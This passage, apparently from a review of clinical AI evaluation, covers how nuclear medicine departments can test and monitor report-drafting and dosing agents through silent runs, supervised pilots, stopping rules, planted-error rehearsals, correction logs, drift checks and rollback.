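A task force of the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging produced the RELAINCE guidelines, which Jha, Bradshaw and colleagues published in 2022 in *Nuclear Medicine and Artificial Intelligence*. The guidelines divide evaluation into proof of concept, technical performance on a clinical task, effect on clinical decisions, and performance after deployment. Each study should end in a claim that names the task, the patients, the imaging process, the method for extracting the answer from the images, and a measure of performance with its reference standard. For the Seoul agent, a claim could read: "In 170 adults having a first FDG PET/CT for lung cancer on three Siemens scanners at one hospital, the agent detected distant metastases with a sensitivity of 70% (95% confidence interval 56% to 81%), scored against the original report." A department that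 uses PSMA tracers can see that this claim doesn't cover its patients.

Jha and colleagues don't require every program to go through every class. If software only describes the patient, they accept a well-designed blinded study on past data. If it recommends a treatment, they want either a prospective study in which its output influences patients' treatment or a well-designed study of real-world use. They leave out fully autonomous systems because the field isn't mature enough.

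That distinction is too lenient for TheraAgent. RELAINCE counts a forecast of a therapy's outcome as description, so testing on past data alone could be enough, even though physicians would probably treat the forecast as a recommendation. A hospital should classify software by how physicians will use its output.

DECIDE-AI covers the supervised pilot. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, consulted 151 experts and agreed on 27 items that a report of a small, live study should contain. The guideline doesn't cover a silent run, because "live" means that the decisions affect patients. It treats the physicians who use the software as participants, because their experience affects the result. It makes a comparison group optional, since small studies can rarely prove that software works better than usual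 care. It covers only reporting, so a badly designed pilot could comply with every item if its report were honest.

MOSAIC-PET, which Muneer and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest to listing reasons to stop. The last column compares its criteria with the Seoul agent's results on past patients.

| Domain | Example of a reason to stop | Seoul agent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular fidelity | SUV errors that matter clinically, or loss of small or faint lesions | Missed several small metastases; SUVs not scored |
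| Organ and anatomic grounding | Many false findings in organs with normal uptake | Often called bowel or pelvic activity metastatic |
| Semantic faithfulness | An unsupported stage, lesion, SUV or comparison | Gave many wrong stages; wording not scored |
| Adaptability | A clear drop in performance for a subgroup or tracer | One hospital, one tracer |
| Integration and clinical impact | No net time saved, automation bias, or worse readings | No readers tested |
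| Continuous governance | Drift that nobody can detect, or unclear accountability | Steps logged; stability over time not studied |

Muneer and colleagues call the framework unvalidated and warn against using it as a certification score. Its criteria include no numerical thresholds, so a hospital has to choose its own. Read strictly, the criteria would stop any language model over a single unsupported SUV, while the term "material degradation" could mean almost anything.

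Silent evaluation has no guideline of its own yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance and wide variation in terms and reporting. A collaboration called Project CANAIRI is developing guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### A silent run that exposed a broken program

An example from outside nuclear medicine shows the value of this stage most clearly. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a single-task program from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past images it reached an area under the curve of 0.90. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients while clinicians worked as usual without seeing its predictions.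 The area under the curve fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and at the team's threshold the program flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructed right kidneys. Giving the program the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the area under the curve only to 0.51. The image files caused most of the problem. The program was trained on processed JPEG files, but the new images were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysing them, the area under the curve rose to 0.85.

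The team had repaired the program using the patients who exposed the fault, so it needed new patients to test the repair. A second silent run, with 711 kidney examinations from 202 patients, gave an area under the curve of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup Kwong and colleagues could assess, which they regard as support for the program's safety. But the figure for girls is based on only six examinations with an obstruction, and the figure for infants with two swollen kidneys on a single examination.

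A PET department could have a similar fault if its archive stores images already converted to SUV but its live feed sends raw counts. An agent with a fallback method, like the one in Seoul, might produce a plausible draft from a file it had misread, which would hide the problem.

For an agent that helps select treatment, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) suggests also recording whether the necessary data are available in time, how long an answer takes, and how often the software encounters a kind of patient it was never built for. A silent test of TheraAgent's survival prediction would need a full year of follow-up after the last patient joined to observe the outcomes.

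### Prospective studies in nuclear medicine

No published study appears to have tested an AI agent prospectively in nuclear medicine. Muneer and colleagues searched the literature up to 11 July 2026 and compared ten PET/CT systems, including the Seoul agent. None had gone through a prospective study of clinical impact.

There is some prospective evidence for other AI in nuclear medicine. *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* describes a study of 200 PET/CT reports from a hospital division in Ottawa between September and December 2024. Trainees wrote the findings for all 200 reports and the concluding impression for 100, while ChatGPT-4o wrote the impression for the other 100. The trainees could open clinical notes, pathology results and earlier scans, but the model worked only from the trainees' text and did not have to find lesions itself.

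Katsari, Penna and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence for reduced dose 18F-FDG PET examinations*, tested image-enhancing software at an Italian PET centre. Each patient received two thirds of the usual tracer activity and had two PET scans in a row. The software processed the scan of standard length, and the other scan ran longer to imitate a full-activity scan. The department could therefore compare the two images from each patient, and had a conventional image to fall back on. A pilot of an agent should also keep a conventional reading available.

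For evidence on outcomes, nuclear medicine still has to look to trials in other fields, such as the Swedish one in breast screening.

### What a silent run can't show

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software in which the hospital hid the output from everyone treating the patients. This removed the risk of automation bias, but it also made the bias impossible to measure. A silent run also can't measure what share of the agent's errors physicians will catch when they later review its drafts, or how long corrections will take.

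Silent runs have a further limitation for agents, which may need to interact with people. For example, an agent that finds two conflicting weights for a patient has to ask someone which is right. Nobody answers in a silent run, so the team can't see what the agent would do with the reply. For safety, the hospital must also block any action that would change a record or an appointment, so the run can't test what the agent does after such a change.

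During the silent run, physicians write their reports without seeing the agent's draft, so every report provides an independent comparison. Once they start using the agent, only extra blinded readings can provide one.

### When the hidden output is right

During the silent run, the agent may find a metastasis that the physician missed. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the general problem that hiding output someone could act on complicates informed consent. Showing the treating physicians every hidden finding would end the silent run, and most of the findings might be false. At the Seoul agent's rate, 400 scans would produce about 101 false reports of distant metastases, or about five a week in a department that does 20 scans a week.

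A reasonable compromise is to have a physician outside the treating team review every possible missed metastasis within two working days, and before any treatment. The reviewer first reads the scan without the draft, then checks the location the agent marked. If the lesion looks real, the reviewer contacts the physician who signed the report, who decides whether to correct it. The test team still scores the original report and the agent's original answer. The run is no longer strictly silent because this review influences care, but protecting the patient matters more.

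The NHS team reviewed its outputs afterwards on anonymized data. A hospital that does the same needs someone who holds the re-identification key and can trace a finding back to the patient.

Two working days would be too late for dose checks. If the agent finds a signed reduction to 5.9 GBq an hour before an injection of 7.4 GBq, somebody must see the warning immediately. A physicist could watch for these warnings during the run, or the department could test the search on treatments that have already taken place.

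The protocol should specify all this before the first scan, even where approval is easy to get. The NHS hospital treated its run as a service evaluation. In the United States, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the review board must also assess whether the software is a medical device.

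### A plan for one department

Suppose a department performs 20 PSMA PET/CT scans and four Pluvicto injections a week. The numbers below are examples and would need adjusting to local conditions.

The **silent run** covers 400 consecutive scans over 20 weeks. The agent has read-only access and writes its drafts to a sealed folder. If 30% of the men have distant metastases, the run includes 120 men with them and 280 without. That is enough to measure a sensitivity near 90% and a specificity near 80% to within about five percentage points each.

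A second physician reads every scan on which the agent and the signed report disagree, plus a random tenth of the others. This physician sees neither the agent's draft nor the report and doesn't know why each scan was selected. The random tenth is included to find errors that the agent and the first physician share. If the agent and the report disagree on 34% of scans, as in Seoul for lymph nodes, the second physician has to read 136 scans with disagreements and 26 random ones. These 162 extra readings would take about 40 hours at 15 minutes each.

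The pilot starts only if the lower end of each confidence interval is above the minimum the department set beforehand and the team can explain every failed run. The agent's version stays the same throughout.

The supervised pilot covers 300 scans over 15 weeks. A computer randomly assigns half the scans to be reported with the agent's draft and half to be reported as usual. For scans with a draft, the physician notes the suspicious sites and the stage before opening the draft, then corrects it and signs. A second physician reads all 300 scans before the tumour board meets, without knowing which had a draft, and a third settles disagreements. These extra readings add at least 75 hours, which is probably the largest cost of the pilot.

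The department times each report from opening the scan to signing. If reading times have a standard deviation of six minutes, 150 scans in each group give about an 80% chance of detecting a two-minute difference. The software stores the draft with the signed version so the team can count changes to the stage, a lesion or a number separately from changes in wording.

Corrections can use up the time saved. Suppose a good draft saves three minutes, and one that needs correcting takes eight minutes longer than a good one. If a quarter of the drafts need correcting, the average saving is 3 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 minute per scan. If 40% do, the agent adds an average of 0.2 minutes per scan. It saves time only if fewer than 37.5% of drafts need correcting.

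### Rules for stopping

People who have spent a year preparing a pilot tend to find reasons to continue, so the department should write the stopping rules before the pilot starts and give someone outside the project the power to stop it. The pilot should halt the same day if any of these happens even once: a draft appears under the wrong patient's name, an output takes effect without approval, or the agent attempts something on the forbidden list, even if the order system blocks it.

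Physicians also sign reports with wrong stages when they work without an agent, so the decision to pause the pilot should depend on how many there are. The department might pause it if the second reading reveals five or more wrong stages among the first 50 signed reports that had a draft, or ten or more among all 150. The table shows how often each rule would trigger a pause at the error rates calculated earlier for the Seoul agent with three assumed reviewers, from the most careful to the least.

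| True rate of wrong stages in signed reports | Chance of 5 or more in 50 | Chance of 10 or more in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3% | 3% |
| 7.8% | 35% | 74% |
| 18.9% | 97% | Over 99% |

The early rule reliably stops only a very bad combination of agent and reviewer. At a rate of 7.8%, the pilot would pass the first check about two times in three, and even the final check would miss the problem about one time in four. A stricter rule would catch more problems but also stop more acceptable pilots. When a rule triggers, the team should look at the reports written without a draft before blaming the agent, since the scans may have been unusually difficult.

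### Why 300 treatments without a dosing error prove little

Counting works much less well for the injections, because serious dosing errors are rare. Suppose that without an agent, one treatment in 2,000 has a serious dosing error, and that the agent triples this to three in 2,000. The chance of seeing no such error in 300 treatments is 0.9995³⁰⁰ = 86% without the agent and 0.9985³⁰⁰ = 64% with it. A hospital whose risk had tripled would still probably see no serious dosing errors in 300 treatments, which would take almost a year and a half at four a week.

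By the rule of three, the department would need about 6,000 treatments without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000. That would take nearly 29 years.

Most of those treatments also can't reveal the most likely mistake, which is missing a dose reduction. If 6% of them have a reduced dose, only 18 of 300 test whether the agent catches a reduction. Even if it catches all 18, its true miss rate could still be about 15%.

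### Rehearsals with planted errors

A department can test its safeguards by creating errors deliberately rather than waiting for rare ones to occur. It should use invented patients in a test copy of the order system, and vials that nobody can inject, because if a safeguard failed during a test with a real patient, that patient would receive a wrong dose. The rehearsals below are based on errors that American hospitals have reported.

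| Planted error | Safeguard under test | The rehearsal fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The directive omits a signed reduction to 5.9 GBq | The agent's record search and the authorized user | An order for 7.4 GBq reaches the radiopharmacy |
| A message says the physician has approved 7.4 GBq | The rule that orders come only from the order system | A technologist starts preparing the vial |
| A Lutathera vial stands ready for a Pluvicto patient | The label scan | The system releases the vial |
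| The agent's record search fails without an alarm | Staff, who should notice that the check didn't run | Staff take the missing alarm as an all-clear |

A label scanner that rejects a wrong code once will almost certainly reject it again, so a few attempts are enough until the software changes. People's performance varies with the day and the workload, so most rehearsals should test the steps that depend on people. Some steps need real equipment. A simulated dose calibrator reading can't show whether staff would choose the wrong setting, so testing for that error requires a source of known activity.

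A hospital can combine these results with those of the silent run. Suppose the agent prepares 300 hidden orders, of which three (1%) have the wrong activity, and staff and software then catch all 60 planted errors. By the rule of three, up to 5% of errors could still get through, so the estimated rate of wrong injections is at most 1% × 5%, or one in 2,000. The 1% is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%, so a cautious hospital would quote about one in 700. That is still a much lower limit than 300 treatments without an error would give, since they rule out only rates above one in 100.

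The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Staff who expect a test will look more carefully, so the department should spread the tests over several months and not announce the dates. It should also vary the errors, because a team that has already seen the missing reduction five times will catch it more easily.

There is little published support for such rehearsals. The orthopaedic guide requires researchers to document stress tests with difficult images before they move on from the silent run, but those tests cover only the software, not the people working with it.

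### Are staged trials too slow?

The plan above takes 35 weeks, plus time for approvals and analysis. Other proposals are slower. *A questionnaire-based model to prioritize additional support during HIV testing encounters* suggests, as a planning example, a silent phase of 6 to 12 months and then about a year of randomized evaluation. The Seoul agent ran on a preview version of a language model, and the developer may replace such a model before a trial that long ends. Critics can fairly object that the hospital would then have good evidence about software it can no longer buy, and that patients would have gone without a better version in the meantime.

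This objection applies most to the clinical-impact study. If 4% of scan reports led to a wrong treatment decision and an agent could halve that, a trial would need about 1,140 scans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A department with 20 scans a week would take more than two years, so several hospitals would have to share the work. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomized trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as an earlier check, using a result that is available sooner and correlates with the outcome of interest.

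The objection is weaker for the earlier stages, because much of the work can be reused when the version changes. The department can keep the 400 scans from the silent run, with their second readings, and run a new version on them in a few days. It should hold some of the scans back from the developer, who could otherwise tune the agent to the test. The rehearsals mostly test the order system and the staff, which a new language model doesn't replace. Vasey and colleagues also accept changes to the software during an early live study, as long as the team makes them safely and reports them. A hospital that changes the agent during the study needs a procedure for approving the new version, and it can't pool the results from before and after the change as if they came from one agent.

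Even if it has been tested on old scans, each new version needs at least a short silent run on live data, perhaps two weeks, to show that files still arrive and convert correctly. The Toronto program failed because the live images arrived in a different format, and rerunning it on the archive would not have revealed that.

The length of the stages should depend on what the agent does. The joint radiology statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls for more assessment as software becomes more autonomous. Two years of trials would be hard to justify for an agent that drafts sentences a physician checks against the images. But if an agent's answer can keep a patient from receiving a drug or change the dose, the developer's release schedule doesn't justify shortening the stages.

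## Learning from expert corrections and monitoring routine use

After an agent passes its pilot, physicians will correct its drafts every working day, and the department will want the agent to learn from those corrections. But corrections can introduce errors as well as remove them, and the collected corrections can make the agent look more accurate than it is. Scanners, tracers and software also keep changing after the pilot. No published study appears to have followed a nuclear medicine agent through routine use, so most of the evidence comes from other medical AI, agents outside medicine and physicians.

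### How a correction reaches the agent

A physician can correct the agent within a single case, for example by rejecting a draft and asking for a new one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections with language models and agents on written hospital cases, mostly in cardiology. At the first error, the software received either a bare instruction to reconsider or a full correction stating the problem, the right action and the reason. In a sample of 150 errors, the full correction fixed 73.6% and the bare instruction 24.8%. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the full corrections and 19.7% of the bare instructions. A reviewer who asks for a new draft therefore has to read all of it, not just the corrected sentence.

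A correction of this kind has no effect on the next patient. A lasting change to the agent can take one of three routes.

| Route | Takes effect | How to undo it | How it can teach an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt or rule | With the next patient | Restore the earlier text | A rule written for one case applies to all |
| New entry in a library or case memory | With the next similar patient | Delete the entry and everything derived from it | The agent copies a wrong example |
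| Retraining | After weeks or months | Return to the previous version | Wrong labels become part of the model |

A rule can quickly reduce one kind of error while causing another. An instruction to ignore faint chest uptake, for example, would remove most of the Seoul agent's false alarms about lymph nodes, but the agent would also start to miss faint nodes that contain cancer. The department would see fewer corrections the next day and might conclude that the rule had worked.

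A retrieval library is a collection of documents that software searches for material relevant to the current case. In *Empowering PET imaging reporting with retrieval-augmented large language models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot access to 211,813 past PET reports from Seoul National University Hospital. For each question, the software retrieved the five most similar reports and the language model answered from them. In 16 of 19 tests, all three physicians rating the system found the retrieved cases relevant. An agent could use the same kind of library, but it would also retrieve any mistakes in the old reports.

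Agents tend to copy the examples they retrieve, as Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One of their tests used an agent that answers questions about health records. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, it got 16.9% of the questions right. When it stored every answer it gave, accuracy fell to 13.0%, and when it stored only correct answers, accuracy rose to 38.9%. The team simulated the reviewer by checking answers against the known solutions, so the 38.9% figure assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake. When a language model checked the answers instead, accuracy was 31.4%. On a driving task, though, using a language model as the checker led to worse results than keeping the memory fixed.

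Deleting a bad entry may not be enough. A wrong rule can influence an agent's later work, and the agent can then derive the same rule again from its records of that work (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026). *More Memory, Worse Agents* suggests keeping the records but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, although errors can still persist in the records. A hospital should log which stored cases the agent retrieved for each patient, so that staff can trace what a bad entry has affected. These logs are especially important for a memory like TheraAgent's, where one wrongly recorded outcome can shift the response rate of a pattern based on only three patients by 33 percentage points.

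Retraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, so the department can't remove a single bad example afterwards. It has to go back to the previous version or train again without the example. A hospital is more likely to retrain the program that outlines tumours than the commercial language model that directs it. Kaiser and colleagues warn that labelling errors pass directly into both a model's training and its evaluation, so a test using labels from the same source may not reveal them.

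### What a correction record should hold

A signed report shows the physician's final text, but not what the agent got wrong or why the physician disagreed. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that logs each run's input, output, time, model version and clinician response. A useful record for an agent that drafts PSMA reports might look like this invented example.

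| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Original output | Lymph node metastasis in the left pelvis, SUV 14.2 |
| Edit | Urine in the left ureter, no pelvic metastasis |
| Reason | Agent mistook normal uptake for tumour |
| Evidence | CT shows no node at that site; no biopsy or later scan yet |
| Reviewer | Name, and whether this person read the scan before seeing the draft |
| Software version | Versions of the language model, prompt, outlining tool and library |

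The evidence field in a correction record shows whether the correction rests on an opinion or a confirmed finding. If a scan six months later shows a growing node at the site of a correction, staff can find the record and reverse the correction. The version field records which version of the agent made the error. Without it, the department could spend weeks fixing an error that an update had already removed.

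The reason for an override matters because the agent may have been right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources of overrides. The clinician may know something that isn't in the record, disagree about the same facts, lack time or staff, follow a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to do what the software recommends. In one of the paper's examples, 35 out of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart drug because they are unsure how to start it. Software that treated these rejections as medical judgments would stop recommending a good drug. The paper comes from a company, Altitude, and proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

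The same could happen in nuclear medicine. Suppose an agent recommends a dosimetry scan after the first Pluvicto injection, and staff often skip the scan because no physicist is available. If the agent learned from every skipped scan, it would stop recommending the scan, and the department would lose its record of the staff shortage.

Physicians won't fill in a long form for every edit. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls feedback on AI errors vital for safety but warns against adding much to clinicians' workload. The software can record the draft, the edit, the reviewer and the versions. The physician then only has to choose a reason from a short menu and, if the edit changes the stage or the treatment, add the evidence.

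### Why a correction log overstates sensitivity

A correction log contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose 200 patients have distant metastases. The agent finds them in 140 patients and misses them in 60, and the reviewers add 30 of those 60. The log then contains 170 patients with metastases, of whom the agent found 140:

Sensitivity in the log = 140 ÷ (140 + 30) = 82%

True sensitivity = 140 ÷ 200 = 70%

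The 30 patients whose metastases nobody noticed appear in the log as correct negative results. If the department retrains the agent on the log, these cases become examples of healthy patients, and the agent learns to miss similar lesions.

The error in the log grows as the reviewing gets worse.

| Missed patients whom reviewers catch | Sensitivity in the log | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 70% | 70% |
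| 30 of 60 | 82% | 70% |
| 15 of 60 | 90% | 70% |
| 0 of 60 | 100% | 70% |

If reviewers gradually come to trust the agent and check its work less, the sensitivity calculated from the log could rise from 82% to 90% without any change to the software.

Blinded rereading of a random sample can reveal the gap. Suppose the 200 patients were among 1,000 scanned in a year, and that the signed reports contain no false metastases. Then 170 reports mention metastases and 830 don't. A second physician rereads a random 200 of those 830 scans without seeing the draft or the report, and finds metastases in seven. At that rate, the 830 scans would include about 29 missed patients (7 ÷ 200 × 830). About 199 patients therefore had metastases, and the agent's sensitivity was about 70% (140 ÷ 199). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 77%, which excludes the 82% in the log.

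Sampling from the negative reports is much more efficient than sampling from all reports. A random 100 of the 1,000 scans would include only about 20 patients with metastases, and the interval would run from about 46% to 88%. The 200 rereadings would take 50 hours a year at 15 minutes each.

The rereader's task is difficult because only about one in 28 of these scans contains a missed metastasis, and people who label images tend to overlook findings this rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested a remedy in online labelling contests, which mixed images with known answers among the unlabelled ones and gave participants feedback on the known images. Participants missed fewer rare findings when about half of the known images were positive. The department could similarly add scans with confirmed metastases to the rereader's list. A third physician,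 a biopsy or a later scan should then settle each disagreement, since a few false findings by the rereader would make the agent look worse than it is.

### Treatment outcomes as feedback

Patient outcomes provide feedback that doesn't depend on how carefully a reviewer reads a scan, but they arrive late. Chen and colleagues designed TheraAgent to update its memory when a patient's outcome becomes known. With injections six weeks apart, it takes up to about three months to establish whether a patient has a PSA response within two cycles, and a year to establish whether they survive beyond 12 months. By then the hospital may be using a different version of the agent.

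A more serious problem is that the hospital only learns how the drug works in men who received it. Suppose 40% of men with a certain pattern of metastases would respond. The chance that the first three such men all fail to respond is 0.6³, or about 22%. The memory would then record a response rate of zero for that pattern. If physicians stop treating these men as a result, no new outcomes will arrive to correct the record. If they treat only the fittest, the new outcomes will come only from unusually fit men.

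*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations monitor AI, adds that a clinical AI's recommendation can itself change the outcome. For example, a physician who reads "no response expected" might stop the drug after one injection, which could keep the man's PSA from falling by half. The memory would then record the prediction as correct.

The department can limit the damage by recording every man referred for the therapy, including those it didn't treat, and by showing each response rate with the number of men it is based on. Neither step shows how the untreated men would have responded.

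### When experts disagree

Two physicians may correct an agent in conflicting ways. If one usually deletes faint pelvic nodes and the other usually keeps them, an agent that learns from similar cases will produce a draft that follows whichever physician corrected the most similar case. The draft may then seem to confirm that physician's habit.

Some of this disagreement comes from unclear instructions. Kaiser and colleagues recommend that several readers label each scan independently, using the same written criteria. They cite a study without AI in which a one-hour training session made measurements more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the lowest value rose from 0.86 to 0.91 between readers, and from 0.81 to 0.92 when the same reader repeated the measurements.

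Other disagreements remain after training because the image is ambiguous. A majority vote would hide this ambiguity from the agent. The department should instead store both readings and have the draft describe the node as uncertain until a later scan resolves the ambiguity. Before a correction becomes a general rule, the department should require a second physician to review the case without seeing the first one's edit. A language model is a poor substitute for the second physician because, in tests by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the model that scored decisions differed from clinicians most on how much harm a decision could do.

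### Whether physicians lose skill

The evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. In one study that Sánchez reviews, physicians found adenomas (polyps that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics adopted such software and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

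A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 physicians in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after use of the software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Physicians | Before | With AI | After removal |
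|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced group's rate after the software was removed was almost the same as before. But the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Most of the physicians also performed only 100 to 300 examinations with the software, while a nuclear medicine physician might read with an agent for years.

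Both studies suggest how a PET department could measure its physicians' loss of skill, though neither shows how much they will lose. Each physician could read scans without the agent one day a week, and some of these scans could go into the blinded rereading. This would also give trainees practice at searching a whole scan, and the department would know that its physicians can still manage when the agent is unavailable.

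### Monitoring for change

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* recommends re-evaluating every AI tool at least once a year and testing each new version locally. When the language model or the prompt changes, a department can run the old and new versions on the fixed set of scans kept from its silent run and compare their answers. If the stage differs on 20 of 400 scans, a physician has to review only those 20. Suppose the old version was right on 14 of them and the new one on 6. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so the department should test more scans before switching.

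Old scans can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, because they came from the previous one. Staff should scan a container with a known activity on both machines, then test the agent on new patients' images with its output hidden. A new tracer needs its own test set.

Between these tests, the department can watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the data or in the agent's performance. Muneer and colleagues warn that SUVs can shift after a scanner upgrade, a new reconstruction method or a model update while the images still look good. If an update raises every SUV by 15%, a lesion that measured 9 now measures 10.4 and exceeds a fixed cut-off of 10, although the tumour hasn't changed. The department could detect many such shifts by tracking the average SUV in healthy liver separately for each scanner and tracer.

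Other useful measures are the share of scans with missing data, the share on which the agent used a fallback method, and the share of drafts that report metastases. These numbers vary a lot in a small department. If 30% of patients have metastases and the department does 20 scans a week, it should expect six patients with metastases a week. By chance alone, it will see ten or more in two or three weeks of the year. Monthly totals give fewer false alarms, though the department may take longer to notice a sudden fault.

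The joint radiology statement also suggests continuously comparing the AI's output with the final report as a proxy for accuracy. For an agent that drafts reports, this has the same weakness as the correction log, because the draft influences the final report.

The override rate, the share of drafts that physicians change, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose physicians correct the stage in 30% of drafts in January and 15% in June. If blinded rereading shows that 34% of drafts had a wrong stage in January and 17% in June, the agent has improved and the reviewers still catch almost nine errors in ten. If 34% were still wrong in June, the reviewers are now missing more than half. The rate could also fall because the scans have become easier. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, and regard those acceptances as almost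 uninformative. Planted errors, like those in the pilot, can show whether reviewers are still checking.

### Rollback, shutdown and incident reports

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. On the PACS-AI platform, a result outside the set limits triggers a new silent evaluation, followed by a rollback if the problem remains. An agent's parts can change separately, so the department needs a saved copy of the whole combination: the language model's version, the prompts, the tools, the permissions, and the library or memory. For example, restoring an earlier prompt won't fix an error caused by a case added to the memory.

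Rollback also doesn't correct reports that physicians have already signed. Staff need to list every patient whose draft or order came from the faulty version, starting with those who have an injection scheduled, and a physician has to review each case.

Some failures should shut the agent down instead. The department should keep the pilot's rules for stopping on the same day, for example when a draft appears under the wrong patient's name. The joint radiology statement advises hospitals to decide beforehand whom to notify, what action to take and how to work while they look for the cause. For an agent, the department needs a manual routine that staff practise, with paper or ordinary software for the dose checks and enough physicians to read the scans. If it has used the time the agent saved to see extra patients, it also has to decide which appointments it would postpone.

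Anyone who uses the agent should be able to report a problem with one click that attaches the draft, the versions and the tool log. The reports should include mistakes that someone caught in time, which the NRC's medical event reports leave out. A department that counts these near misses can start to replace the guesses in its failure analysis with the counts. Events above the NRC's threshold still need a formal report, whether or not an agent contributed.

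### Changes by the manufacturer and its suppliers

A significant change to an authorized medical device normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review certain changes in advance, together with the device, so that the manufacturer can later make them without a new submission for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes and their possible effects, and to explain how they will develop, test and introduce them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that such a plan should include acceptance criteria, notice to users and conditions for rollback, and that the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

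A plan could, for example, allow the manufacturer to retrain a lesion-outlining program on images from a new scanner if the program's sensitivity on a fixed test stays above 90%. It could not allow the manufacturer to turn that program into one that recommends treatment. The plan covers only the manufacturer's changes, so a department that wants to add its own rules or cases should ask the manufacturer in writing which edits are allowed.

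Plans of this kind are harder to write for an agent built on another company's language model. The agent's manufacturer has to describe changes in advance, but the supplier decides when to update or withdraw the model and may not disclose what it changed. According to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), FDA's August discussion paper suggests letting suppliers voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, much as the maker of a gel capsule can for drugs that use it. This would help FDA assess the agent, but it wouldn't warn the hospital about updates. The idea is still a proposal, and according to RAPS's *GenAI*, commenters gave FDA competing advice on the paper.

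Hospitals can partly protect themselves through the contract, which should name a fixed model version and require the supplier to give several months' notice of any change and keep the old version available while the department tests the new one. They can also run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no supplier can change it. The Seoul team got broadly similar results with one such model, Gemma 4 26B, but a hospital would need suitable hardware and staff to maintain it.

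The department can run the agent on the same few scans every morning and compare the stages and SUVs with the previous day's, which may reveal an unannounced change. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the department has tested its replacement, the agent should stay off until the tests are complete.
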